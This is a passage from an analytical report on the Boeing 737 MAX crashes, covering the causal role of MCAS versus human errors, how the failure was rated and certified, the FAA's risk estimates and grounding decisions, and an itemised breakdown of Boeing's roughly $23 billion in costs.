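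This finding attributes the deaths to people whose deception led to inadequate pilot training, which is close to KNKT's point about missing guidance. It depends on a prediction about what trained pilots would have done, which no jury tested because the case ended without a trial. The prediction is easier to believe for Lion Air, because airlines had instructions for using the cutout switches by the time of the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019. However, reading an instruction on a tablet is a poor substitute for practice in a simulator.

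Boeing has accepted more responsibility than the investigators assigned to it. In November 2021 it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in the families' civil cases in Chicago, leaving the courts to decide only the compensation. At a trial in August 2026, Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband Mick Ryan died on the flight, heard the company admit 100 per cent responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*).

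Boeing's admission of liability settles who has to pay. It is weak evidence about the engineering causes, because a company can accept a claim in full for other reasons, such as avoiding a long public trial. Still, Boeing chose not to use the French and American criticism of the crew to argue in court for shared responsibility.

### Removing one cause at a time

One way to test a cause is to ask whether the people on board would have lived without it if everything else had been the same.

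Without MCAS, the passengers of Lion Air 610 would almost certainly have landed safely. The flight of 28 October is close to a test of this, because the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor landed safely after its crew cut power to the trim. That crew had a third pilot to help, but KNKT also judged that the workload on flight 610, though high, should have been manageable until the crew retracted the flaps and MCAS activated. Neither accident aircraft was near a stall, so neither needed MCAS.

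There is no matching flight for Ethiopian 302. Without MCAS, the stabilizer would have stayed at about 4.6 units, where the autopilot had left it, and the crew would have had no reason to cut the power to the trim. After the first MCAS command, the captain kept the aircraft almost level by pulling with 100 to 125 pounds of force, according to the BEA. He would have needed far less force without the extra 2.5 degrees of nose-down trim. The crew would still have been flying too fast and hardly talking to each other, so an accident would have been possible, but a dive like the one that killed them would have been very unlikely.

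Removing the other factors one at a time gives more mixed results. Boeing's wrong assumptions and the approval of a single sensor did harm only through MCAS, so removing them means changing MCAS, as Boeing later did. The table shows the effect of removing each of the remaining six factors with MCAS unchanged.

| Factor removed | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing guidance on MCAS | Crash less likely, though the previous crew survived without guidance | Airlines already had some guidance, and the crash still happened |
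| Missing AOA DISAGREE message | Uncertain: it might have led mechanics to the sensor the night before | Uncertain: a message would not have stopped the trim |
| Miscalibrated sensor | No crash | Does not apply |
| Doubtful installation test | No crash, if the engineer had acted on the result | Does not apply |
| Incomplete log | Probably no crash | Does not apply |
| Weak crew performance | Probably no crash | Probably no crash, if the crew had trimmed fully or kept the speed down |

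Utomo's claim is true of the miscalibrated sensor and probably of the installation test. It is doubtful for the missing message, and nobody can show that guidance alone would have prevented the crash of flight 610.

MCAS and several human errors were each necessary for the Lion Air deaths. Calling the crash an automation failure is accurate but incomplete, since a correctly calibrated sensor or a proper test would also have prevented it.

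The Ethiopian crash supports a stronger conclusion about the software. It involved none of the Lion Air crash's maintenance problems (the repair error, the doubtful test and the incomplete log), and the airline had received some guidance, yet 157 people died. The sensors on the two aircraft failed for unrelated reasons, the crews came from different airlines, and MCAS was the main thing the accidents had in common. This makes it hard to argue that the pilots mattered more than the design. The pilots' mistakes probably ended their chance of recovery, but without MCAS they probably would not have faced such a severe emergency.

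The evidence does not support a percentage split between software and people for either crash. The AI laws do not require one, since their phrase "materially contribute" allows for other causes. Calling the crashes an "automation failure" does not mean that the software malfunctioned, since MCAS ran as Boeing had specified.

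## How the risk was rated before certification and after the first crash

MCAS could rely on a single vane because Boeing's engineers had rated a false activation as "major". A higher rating would have required a different design. Much of the argument about the aircraft's certification concerns how the engineers arrived at that rating and what the FAA knew when it accepted it.

### Major, hazardous and catastrophic failures

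The designers of an airliner list the ways each system can fail and classify each failure by its worst credible effect. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The definitions below come from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the current rule for large airliners. The probabilities come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular that advises manufacturers on how to comply.

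| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Events this would allow in 480 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, significantly more work for the crew, or distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 4,800 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to do its tasks reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the pilots | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 48 |
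| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 0.5 |

The last column is based on a fleet of 4,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 40 years. The FAA aims for no catastrophic failures in the whole life of an aircraft type, and an expected total of half an event comes close to that. The limits apply to each failure separately, so an airliner with a hundred possible catastrophic failures, all exactly at the limit, would crash about once in ten million flight hours.

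The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple" for this purpose, so that is the minimum for an aviation "catastrophe". The threshold in the AI laws is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

A catastrophic failure must also never result from a single fault. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and ensure that the aircraft would survive. Until 2024 this principle appeared mainly in FAA guidance. A 1988 circular advised manufacturers that a failure with a single cause could not, in general, count as extremely improbable. The new rule, in force since 26 September 2024, put the ban on single causes into the regulation itself, along with the definitions in the table. It also limits latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur, and makes safety criteria more consistent across the aircraft's systems.

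Under this system, a mistake about severity does more harm than a mistake about frequency. MCAS can rely on one vane if a false activation counts as major, but not if it counts as catastrophic, even if vanes almost never break.

### How Boeing arrived at "major"

According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing's "major" rating was based on the assumption that a crew would treat a false activation as a runaway stabilizer and respond within four seconds. If a crew did that, the aircraft would never get far out of trim, and the rating would be fair.

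The FAA's guidance to manufacturers assumed similar response times. After the crashes, a panel of regulators from several countries, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, looked for the research behind those times and found none. It also concluded from past accidents that pilots may take much longer. The NTSB found that Boeing had not considered all the alarms that a vane failure sets off along with MCAS. Neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests covered a crew dealing with MCAS and those alarms at once, as both accident crews had to.

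Boeing also had a warning from a 2012 simulator test, in which two of its pilots responded to a runaway stabilizer in a wind-up turn, a steep turn that the pilot keeps tightening. One of them, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the condition "catastrophic", because there was no way to stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer reported this by email on 1 November 2012, and from July 2015 the result also appeared in Boeing's requirements document for MCAS. Boeing updated that document six times up to 2018 but never told the FAA about the result, since no rule specifically required it to.

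Engineers are supposed to classify a failure by its worst credible effect. If a professional test pilot who reacts slowly in a simulator can lose the aircraft, it is hard to call the same outcome not credible for an airline crew that has never heard of the system. The evidence is limited, though, because only one of the two pilots was slow, and a tightening turn is harsher than an ordinary climb.

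Boeing's engineers knew that the rating depended on what pilots could see, and an internal email of May 2014 rated an MCAS failure as minor if the cockpit showed it and major if it did not. In November 2012 the company had planned a warning light for when MCAS failed to activate, but it dropped the light because an existing Speed Trim light would cover the same case. The planned light would not have warned of a false activation, but it would have told pilots that MCAS existed.

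### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The 2012 test involved the original, weaker MCAS. Boeing's managers approved the stronger low-speed version on 30 March 2016. Because MCAS moved the stabilizer at about 0.25 degrees per second, the change made the speed of the pilots' response much more important.

| Pilots respond after | Nose-down movement with the 0.6-degree limit | Nose-down movement with the 2.5-degree limit |
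|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.0 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The old version reached its limit in less than two and a half seconds, so a crew that took ten seconds to respond had no more trim to undo than one that took four. With the new version, the slower crew had two and a half times as much to undo. Boeing's rating now relied more on the assumption that crews would respond within four seconds, and the company had no new evidence to support it.

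In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim during a slow manoeuvre, and the same engineer recommended investigating further. Another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

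A few days later a colleague said the repeated activations were not a safety issue, but conceded that a pilot who kept fighting the software could gradually end up badly out of trim. Both crews lost their aircraft this way. Participants in a review on 22 June 2016 agreed to adjust when MCAS would trigger at low speed. They decided that the possibility of a false reading did not require a redesign, because they expected its other effects, such as the stick shaker, to matter more than MCAS. They also saw no need for further flight tests.

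Boeing later told the committee that its technical experts and pilots had judged crews able to manage repeated activations with well-known techniques. That judgement had some basis, since a crew could hold off MCAS by continuing to trim fully against it, as the Lion Air captain did for more than five minutes. But it assumed that every crew would keep this up for as long as the fault lasted.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner. That version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. The MAX version had none of these protections.

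### What the FAA was told and what it was not

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, they worried that stressing its novelty might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name MCAS internally and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. An entry in the company's compliance database gave cost as a reason, since every new term meant changes to manuals and training.

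Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In September 2020 it wrote to the committee that its employees had repeatedly identified MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. It also said that it had told regulators many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the new version on test flights. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new.

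The FAA was missing details that would have changed the rating. It did not get the ten-second test result, and Boeing did not update the certification plans, or a preliminary safety assessment, to describe the low-speed expansion. The international panel found that the documents Boeing delivered would not have shown FAA engineers which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Different groups in the FAA each had some of the information about MCAS, but nobody had all of it.

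On the morning of 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training material. The official agreed without knowing that MCAS had been strengthened. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew.

The committee said it was difficult to know whether Boeing employees meant to deceive anyone. The 2013 minutes are good evidence of a motive to play MCAS down, but weaker evidence that anyone deliberately withheld the missing test result, which may have stayed inside the company simply because nobody had to send it. Either way, the FAA approved the rating without seeing the most important evidence against it.

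### Delegated certification

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, selected Boeing employees act for the FAA as "authorized representatives". Boeing pays them, but in this role they are supposed to put the interests of the regulator and the public first.

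By November 2016, four months before it certified the MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. MCAS came under two plans for the flight controls. In both, the FAA had at first kept the approval of the key safety analysis for itself, and then it let go:

- In December 2016 it accepted the analysis of the stabilizer system and passed the approval to Boeing.
- In January 2017 it rejected the analysis of the automatic flight system because some information needed correcting, and in the same step it passed the final approval to Boeing.

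The certificate followed in March.

Delegation can work well because a manufacturer's engineers know their aircraft better than any outsider, but it depends on representatives who are willing to raise awkward questions. The record on MCAS is mixed. The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was an authorized representative, and so was the person who approved the plan to present MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim.

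The FAA writes "issue papers" for unusual design features, setting out a problem and what the manufacturer must do about it. The MAX had 88 of them, and none dealt specifically with MCAS. The international panel believed FAA engineers would probably have required one if they had understood the system. It also thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move with the control column.

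FAA staff reviewed the certification of MCAS after the Lion Air crash. Their draft report of February 2019 noted gaps in what Boeing had provided but found no "noncompliances". The committee took this as a sign that the certification system was at fault, since an aircraft model could meet the rules and still crash twice in five months.

### The 132 days between the crashes

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin for the pilots' manual. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey. Boeing and the FAA told crews to treat nose-down trim caused by a false angle-of-attack reading as a runaway stabilizer, but neither document mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked for more information.

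Pilots now had a procedure, and after 10 November their airlines had an explanation of why pilots might need it. The aircraft and its training requirements stayed the same. According to the committee, Boeing wrote to the FAA on 30 January 2019 that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material "remained valid".

In the weeks after the first crash, FAA engineers also estimated that the defect would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it.

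### How TARAM produces an estimate

The engineers used TARAM, the FAA's method for estimating future accidents from a known defect. The FAA relies on its results when it decides whether a defect makes an aircraft unsafe and what to do about it, as the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains. Analysts begin with a "condition under study", in this case a false angle-of-attack reading, and trace a chain of events to an "unsafe outcome", in this case a dive into the ground. In simplified form, the calculation is:

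```
expected crashes = aircraft in the fleet
                   × hours each will still fly
                   × false activations per hour
                   × share of crews that fail to recover
```

To estimate deaths, they also need the number of people on board and the share who would die.

The inputs differ greatly in quality. Airline schedules are a good guide to future flight hours, and repair records give some idea of how often vanes fail. The House Transportation Committee cites a press count of 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds damaged the sensors on American aircraft. The share of crews that would fail to recover is mostly guesswork. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said at a hearing in December 2019 that the FAA had assumed 99 out of 100 crews would cope.

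The 480 million flight hours from the earlier table can show how much depends on that guess, though they are a round figure and not the FAA's own input. If one crew in 100 fails, 15 crashes over those hours would require 1,500 false activations, or about one every 320,000 hours. The fleet flew far fewer hours in the 132 days between the crashes, perhaps 325,000 if it averaged 300 aircraft.

| | Life of the fleet | The 132 days |
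|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | 480 million | 325,000 |
| False activations | 1,500 | 1 |
| Crashes if 1 crew in 100 fails | 15 | 0.01 |
| Crashes if 2 crews in 3 fail | 1,000 | 0.7 |

The third row helps to explain why flying continued. Almost all of the 15 crashes forecast over 40 years would come much later, when thousands of aircraft would be flying. For a small fleet over a few months, the same inputs give about a one in 100 chance of a crash. Boeing was already working on new software, which the FAA expected to make compulsory by April 2019, and officials thought the emergency directive would keep the risk acceptable until then.

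The last row uses the actual outcomes, in which two of the three crews known to have faced a false activation crashed. At that failure rate, one more broken vane would more likely than not cause a second crash, and a second crash came within the 132 days. Three flights are too few to establish the true rate, and two of the crews had received no guidance. But the crew that had received some also crashed, and even a failure rate of one in five would have made the interim risk 20 times what the FAA's assumption implied.

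The FAA's general approach is defensible. Airliners in service often have known defects, and regulators cannot ground a type each time they find one. They need some way to decide which defects can wait, and estimating expected accidents is better than relying on instinct. The MAX decision went wrong because the calculation assumed that pilots would respond as expected, just after a crew had failed to do so. The committee headed its account of the episode "Gambling with the Public's Safety", which seems fair as a description of the decision but harsh on the engineers, whose calculation had produced an alarming number.

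The National Academies found that the FAA's guidance did not explain how officials should account for uncertainty in a TARAM result. Anyone who received the figure of 15 could not tell from it that a different guess about crews would multiply it many times over. The magazine Flying reported that the review, which Congress had ordered, made 13 recommendations with deadlines of six to 18 months. The reviewers also criticised the method's lack of public visibility, because the only national guidance on it was a handbook from 2011.

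The FAA published a draft of a new handbook and policy for comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a trade association for makers of replacement aircraft parts.

### The observed crash rate and the allowed one

Anyone could have made a simpler check by dividing the number of crashes by the hours flown. The MAX entered service in May 2017, and by March 2019 airlines had just under 400 of them. If the fleet grew steadily and each aircraft flew about eight hours a day, the total comes to roughly one million hours:

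```
200 aircraft on average × 660 days × 8 hours = about 1.06 million hours
2 crashes / 1 million hours = 2 per million hours = 2 × 10⁻⁶
allowed for a catastrophic failure            = 1 × 10⁻⁹
ratio                                         = about 2,000
```

The estimate of flight hours is rough, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Even if airlines had received all 400 aircraft on the first day and flown them without ever landing, the fleet would have flown 6.3 million hours, and two crashes in that time would still be more than 300 times the allowed rate.

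At the allowed rate, a fleet would average 0.001 crashes from this cause in a million flight hours. The chance of two or more, as happened with the MAX, would be about one in two million. Even the Lion Air crash alone, after perhaps 700,000 hours, had a chance of about one in 1,400. By November 2018, investigators had linked MCAS to that crash, so this was already strong evidence that Boeing had put the failure in the wrong class.

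Two separate sensor faults sent false readings to MCAS in about a million hours, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is well within the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure. Boeing's rating allowed for false activations at least this often, but Boeing wrongly expected crews to survive them.

### The grounding, country by country

After the second crash, regulators disagreed about how much evidence they needed.

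| Date in March 2019 | Decisions |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China stops MAX flights, and Indonesia follows. The FAA tells other regulators that it will require Boeing's software change by April, and lets flights continue. |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and the European Union, among others, stop flights or close their airspace to the MAX. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, says its review gives no basis for a grounding. |
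| 13 March | Canada stops flights, citing satellite data. The United States follows within hours. |

China and the European regulators acted before anyone had read the flight recorders, because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed minutes after take-off within five months. The FAA wanted data linking the accidents. It got that data on 13 March, when refined satellite tracking showed that the Ethiopian aircraft's path resembled Lion Air's, and investigators found evidence at the crash site that also suggested a link.

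The House Transportation Committee describes the FAA as the last civil aviation authority to ground the aircraft. The FAA had more reason to be suspicious than any other regulator, because it had known since November what MCAS could do and its own engineers had forecast more crashes. It also had a reason for caution, since a regulator that grounds aircraft on suspicion may do so repeatedly without cause.

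### What the 2020 reform law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again. Several of the act's provisions match specific failures in the certification of MCAS.

| What happened with the MAX | What the law changed |
|---|---|
| Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim and kept the ten-second test to itself. | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. Knowingly withholding it can bring civil penalties. |
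| Boeing selected the employees who acted for the FAA. | The FAA must approve new representatives individually, and managers may not interfere with their work. |
| The FAA handed Boeing the approval of the safety analyses that covered MCAS. | The FAA may not delegate the approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. |
| Nobody had tested the four-second assumption under realistic conditions. | The FAA must press manufacturers to document failures clearly, along with pilots' response times to them. |

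The last of these led to the FAA's 2024 circular, which asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions and data. Manufacturers may still use other methods, because the circular is not legally binding.

The law keeps delegation but adds supervision, which is probably the realistic choice for an agency that could not replace thousands of Boeing's engineers. Under the 2024 rule, the rating is still chosen at the start of the process, so a manufacturer that rates a false activation as "major" can still base the system on one sensor if that sensor is reliable enough. The ban on single causes would stop another MCAS only if someone first recognised that the failure could kill, and to judge that, the FAA itself must now examine the assumption about pilots.

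## What the twenty billion dollars consisted of

Boeing's costs are usually put at over $20 billion. Adding up the amounts in the company's annual reports, the two agreements that ended the criminal case, and the jury verdicts in the families' lawsuits gives about $23 billion. Around nine-tenths of that resulted from the grounding, and less than a twentieth is known compensation for the 346 deaths.

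### The estimate of January 2020

Boeing published its 2019 results on 29 January 2020, ten and a half months into the grounding. It lost $636 million in 2019, after a profit of $10.5 billion in 2018. The same day, it updated its estimates of the grounding's cost, which FlightGlobal (2020) put at $18.6 billion in total. The table compares the three parts of that total with Boeing's latest figures, in billions of dollars.

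| Item | January 2020 | Latest | What the money is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer concessions | 8.3 | 9.2 | Compensation to airlines for grounded and undelivered aircraft |
| Added production cost | 6.3 | No later figure | Higher expected cost of building the 737s in Boeing's plans |
| Abnormal production cost | 4.0 | About 5 | The cost of a factory standing idle or running slowly |
| Total | 18.6 | About 20.5 | |

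Almost half of the $18.6 billion was new in Boeing (2020), which announced another $2.6 billion for airlines, another $2.6 billion in added production cost and, for the first time, $4 billion in abnormal cost.

Press accounts differ on the added production cost. Aviation Week's *Boeing Reports First Annual Financial Loss In A Generation* put it at $5.2 billion, but the three costs it lists then sum to $17.4 billion, less than its stated total of more than $18 billion. FlightGlobal's figure includes $3.6 billion from the first nine months of 2019, and the costs it lists add up to its total.

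All three items are costs of grounding the MAX. The estimate includes nothing for the two destroyed aircraft or the people on board.

### What Boeing owed the airlines

In the second quarter of 2019, Boeing recorded its first estimate of what it owed the airlines. The figures below, in millions of dollars, show how that estimate changed and how much of it Boeing had settled. They come from its annual reports for 2020 and 2022 and its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

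| Year | Change in the estimate | Settled by payment | Settled in kind | Still owed at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | +8,759 | 1,237 | 133 | 7,389 |
| 2020 | +498 | 2,188 | 162 | 5,537 |
| 2021 | −14 | 2,535 | 48 | 2,940 |
| 2022 | −16 | 1,031 | 29 | 1,864 |
| 2023 | −27 | 449 | 61 | 1,327 |
| 2024 | +510 | 929 | 267 | 641 |

The increase in 2024 has little or nothing to do with MCAS. That January, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. Regulators temporarily grounded that model, and Boeing took a charge of $443 million, after insurance, for the disruption to airlines. Without the 2024 entry, the changes total $9.2 billion.

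That figure is probably close to final. Boeing had settled all but $641 million by the end of 2024, and its *Segment and Revenue Information* shows no further charge for 2025. The figure is higher than the $8.3 billion of January 2020 partly because Boeing reports the charge against its revenue after insurance, while the liability in the table seems to be before insurance. The liability was already $8.76 billion at the end of 2019, so insurance probably accounts for about half a billion dollars of the gap.

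Much of the compensation was not in cash. At the end of 2020 Boeing still owed $5.5 billion, of which it expected to settle $2.3 billion by charging airlines less for new aircraft and only $0.6 billion in cash. It was still negotiating over most of the rest. An airline that accepted a discount was compensated only if it kept buying Boeing's aircraft. Boeing expected to pay $0.3 billion in cash during 2021 but recorded $2.5 billion in payments that year, so the "payment" column probably includes these price cuts.

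The estimate hardly changed after January 2020, even though the grounding lasted longer than people then expected. AVweb's *Boeing* (2020) reported at the time that the aircraft would probably return to service around the middle of the year, several months earlier than it did. Boeing raised its estimate by only $498 million in 2020, or less than 6 per cent. The most likely reason is the pandemic, because airlines that could not have filled their MAXs in the summer of 2020 lost much less by not having them.

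### What the idle factory cost

Boeing kept building MAXs for about nine months after it had to stop delivering them. It halted production in January 2020 and restarted slowly in May. It had about 425 undelivered MAXs at the end of that year, and two years later it still had about 250 undelivered 737s.

Boeing has to pay for a factory's buildings, staff and equipment however few aircraft it makes there. When output falls far below normal, it treats the excess fixed costs as "abnormal production cost" and writes them off at once. In its annual report for 2020, Boeing raised its estimate of this cost from $4 billion to about $5 billion, of which it had written off $2,567 million by the end of the year.

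The estimate depends on what Boeing defines as a normal production rate, which the pandemic changed. A slower recovery than planned raised the expected cost. Boeing then lowered its normal rate because airlines wanted fewer aircraft, and it cut its workforce. These changes offset the increase. The $5 billion therefore reflects both the grounding and the pandemic, and outsiders cannot separate their effects. Later reports also list abnormal production costs for two other airliners, the 787 and the 777X, which do not belong in a count of the MAX's costs.

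The $6.3 billion of added production cost works differently. Boeing does not calculate its profit on each airliner separately. It estimates the total cost of a large block of aircraft, averages it, and uses the average each time it delivers one. In January 2020 the block for the 737 was 3,100 aircraft, according to Aviation Week. Building them more slowly made the block more expensive:

```
$6.3 billion / 3,100 aircraft = about $2 million per aircraft
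```

This amount, the second largest in the total and the least certain, is a forecast that Boeing would earn about $2 million less on each 737 for years, not a payment due on a particular date. The forecast went out of date almost immediately, because Boeing cut the block by 400 aircraft in early 2020 in response to the pandemic. The company's notes on the grounding in its reports for 2020, 2022 and 2024 do not update the figure.

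Boeing also recorded $744 million ($328 million in 2019 and $416 million in 2020) for other effects of the grounding, including aircraft storage, pilot training, software updates and inventory write-downs.

### The criminal case and the fines

The Justice Department brought its conspiracy charge against Boeing in January 2021, based on the conduct of two former technical pilots. In the same step it agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to a list of commitments. Under this deferred prosecution agreement Boeing had to pay $2.51 billion:

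- a criminal penalty of $243.6 million
- $500 million for the heirs of the people who died
- $1.77 billion for airlines harmed by the grounding

The airlines' part was not new money. Boeing had already included it in its estimate for customer concessions, and payments it had made before the agreement counted towards it. The agreement therefore added only $743.6 million to Boeing's costs. (By coincidence, this almost exactly matches the $744 million for storage, training and software, but the two sums are unrelated.)

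Prosecutors told the court in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In 2025 the two sides reached a non-prosecution agreement under which Boeing would pay or spend another $1.14 billion: a fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the families, and $455 million on its own safety and compliance. The fine is the same size as the one from 2021 but separate from it, and the two total $487.2 million.

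The criminal charges against Boeing over both crashes were dismissed in November 2025, according to Blick's *Crash d'Ethiopian, Boeing condamné à 29 millions de dollars*. The victims' families challenged the dismissal, but an appeals court ruled against them in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case.

Investors also complained that Boeing had misled them. The company warned in its 2020 annual report that an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, might prove costly. Boeing later agreed to pay $200 million for claiming that the MAX was safe, according to Diario Libre's *Jurado de EE. UU. concede 29 millones de dólares a una familia* (2026). In a separate case, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for neglecting safety, and in 2021 the directors' insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million to settle.

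### What the families received

The two agreements with prosecutors set aside $944.5 million for the families, an average of about $2.7 million for each of the 346 people on board. The families' own lawsuits came on top of that. Boeing settled nearly all of them, on terms that remain confidential, and only three had produced a jury verdict by August 2026:

| Date | Awarded to | Amount |
|---|---|---|
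| November 2025 | The widower of a passenger | $28.45 million |
| May 2026 | The family of Samya Stumo, aged 24 | $49.5 million |
| August 2026 | The family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations engineer | $29 million |

All three concerned the Ethiopian crash, for which Boeing had already accepted liability. At the May trial, its lawyer agreed that the family should receive substantial compensation and disputed only the amount. A Chicago jury made the August award, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). Two suits over the Ethiopian crash were still open after that trial. The last suit over the Lion Air crash had been settled in late February.

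The three awards total $106.95 million, an average of almost $36 million. They are a poor guide to the confidential settlements, because the families who went to trial may well have had the strongest claims or turned down the lowest offers. Awards also depend heavily on the victim's expected earnings and on which country's courts hear the case, and Boeing had good reason to settle Indonesian claims for much less than a Chicago jury might award.

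Insurers have probably paid part of the settlements, so their total overstates what the settlements cost Boeing. In its 2020 report, the company said it could not estimate its losses beyond what insurance would cover.

### Adding it up

The table adds the items together, leaving out the airline payments in the 2021 agreement, because the customer concessions already include them.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
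|---|---|
| Customer concessions, without the Alaska Airlines accident | 9.20 |
| Added production cost | 6.30 |
| Abnormal production cost | 5.00 |
| Storage, training, software and write-downs | 0.74 |
| 2021 agreement, without the airlines' part | 0.74 |
| 2025 agreement | 1.14 |
| Settlement over statements to investors | 0.20 |
| Three jury verdicts | 0.11 |
| Total | About 23.4 |

The figure of "over twenty billion" is correct only if it includes forecasts. The costs that Boeing had recorded, agreed to pay or lost in court come to about $14.7 billion. The abnormal production costs that it still expected after 2020 bring the total to $17.1 billion. The total passes twenty billion only with the $6.3 billion of added production cost, which Boeing spread over thousands of future aircraft and did not update.

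The confidential settlements could make up the difference without it if they totaled about $2.9 billion, or more than $8 million for each of the 343 people whose cases did not reach a verdict. That is possible if the Ethiopian settlements were anywhere near the size of the verdicts, but nobody outside the negotiations can check.

The table leaves out some real costs. Boeing borrowed heavily, and its interest bill rose from $475 million in 2018 to $722 million in 2019 and $2,156 million in 2020. The 2019 rise came before the pandemic, so the grounding probably caused much of it. The pandemic and the grounding both contributed to the larger rise in 2020, and Boeing blamed both for its shortage of cash. The table also leaves out any losses that airlines and suppliers bore themselves. However, its figures are before tax, and Boeing could deduct much of this cost from its taxable profit.

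Boeing's overall losses would give the wrong figure for the cost of the crashes. Its $11.9 billion loss in 2020 included a $6.5 billion charge on a different aircraft, the 777X. Its revenue fell by $24.6 billion in 2019, before the pandemic, as airliner deliveries dropped from 806 to 380, but some of that revenue was only delayed, because Boeing delivered many of the aircraft in later years. Boeing also records customer concessions as a reduction in revenue, so adding the fall in revenue to the table would count the concessions twice.

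### The value of the two aircraft

Both accident aircraft were 737-8s, the most common version of the MAX, and were months old. Boeing's list price at the time was about $120 million each, or $240 million for the pair. Airlines rarely pay the list price, and the market value of a nearly new 737-8 was closer to $50 million.

As a rough check on that, Boeing had orders for over 5,400 airliners at the end of 2019, worth $377 billion at the prices it expected to receive.

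```
$377 billion / 5,400 aircraft = about $70 million per aircraft
```

This average includes long-haul aircraft that cost far more than a 737, so the typical MAX must have sold for less than $70 million. Two were therefore worth well under $140 million, and about $100 million is a fair estimate.

Boeing's notes on the grounding do not include the two aircraft among its costs, because the company had already sold and delivered them. The loss fell on the owners and their insurers. Adding $100 million for the two aircraft would raise the $23.4 billion by 0.4 per cent, and using their list price would raise it by 1 per cent. But the aircraft are the only part of the total loss that the crashes physically destroyed, which matters for laws that count damage to property.

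### Lost orders and share value

Some larger figures for the damage to Boeing are based on lost orders. AirInsight calculated that the company's backlog, the value of its undelivered orders, fell by $130 billion between 2018 and 2020. It linked the fall to the MAX and to delays to the 777X, both of which allowed customers to cancel.

About $100 billion of the $130 billion decline in Boeing's backlog came in the first year of the pandemic, when the backlog fell from $463 billion at the end of 2019 to $363 billion a year later. The other $30 billion or so was lost in 2019. A backlog measures future sales, and a lost sale costs a manufacturer only the profit it would have made. Boeing's airliner business earned 13.6 per cent on its sales in 2018, and at that margin $30 billion in orders would have brought in about $4 billion in profit. By the end of 2024 the backlog had recovered to $521 billion,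 more than before the crashes, so much of the loss proved temporary.

The largest figure comes from Boeing's share price, which fell from a high of $440 on 1 March 2019 to $309 on 22 January 2020, according to AVweb.

```
$131 per share × 566 million shares = about $74 billion
```

This is more than three times the total in the table. Measuring from the highest price exaggerates the fall, and investors had other worries, including the market share Boeing was losing to Airbus. But even a fair estimate of the fall should not be added to the total, because shareholders own what is left after Boeing has paid everyone else. The share price falls when they expect compensation, fines and idle factories, so adding their loss to those costs would count most of it twice.

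### Sorted by kind

Once each item has a kind and a cause, the $23.4 billion looks like this:

| Kind | Billions of dollars | Share | What it followed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory costs, with storage, training and software | 12.0 | 51% | The grounding |
| Airlines' losses | 9.2 | 39% | The grounding |
| Penalties and compulsory spending on safety | 1.1 | 5% | What Boeing told the FAA and investors |
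| Compensation for deaths, where known | 1.1 | 4% | The crashes |
| Aircraft destroyed | About 0.1, borne by others | Outside the total | The crashes |
| Lost orders | Perhaps 4 in lost profit for 2019 | Outside the total | Partly the grounding |
| Share value | Up to 74 | Outside the total | Mostly overlaps with the costs above |

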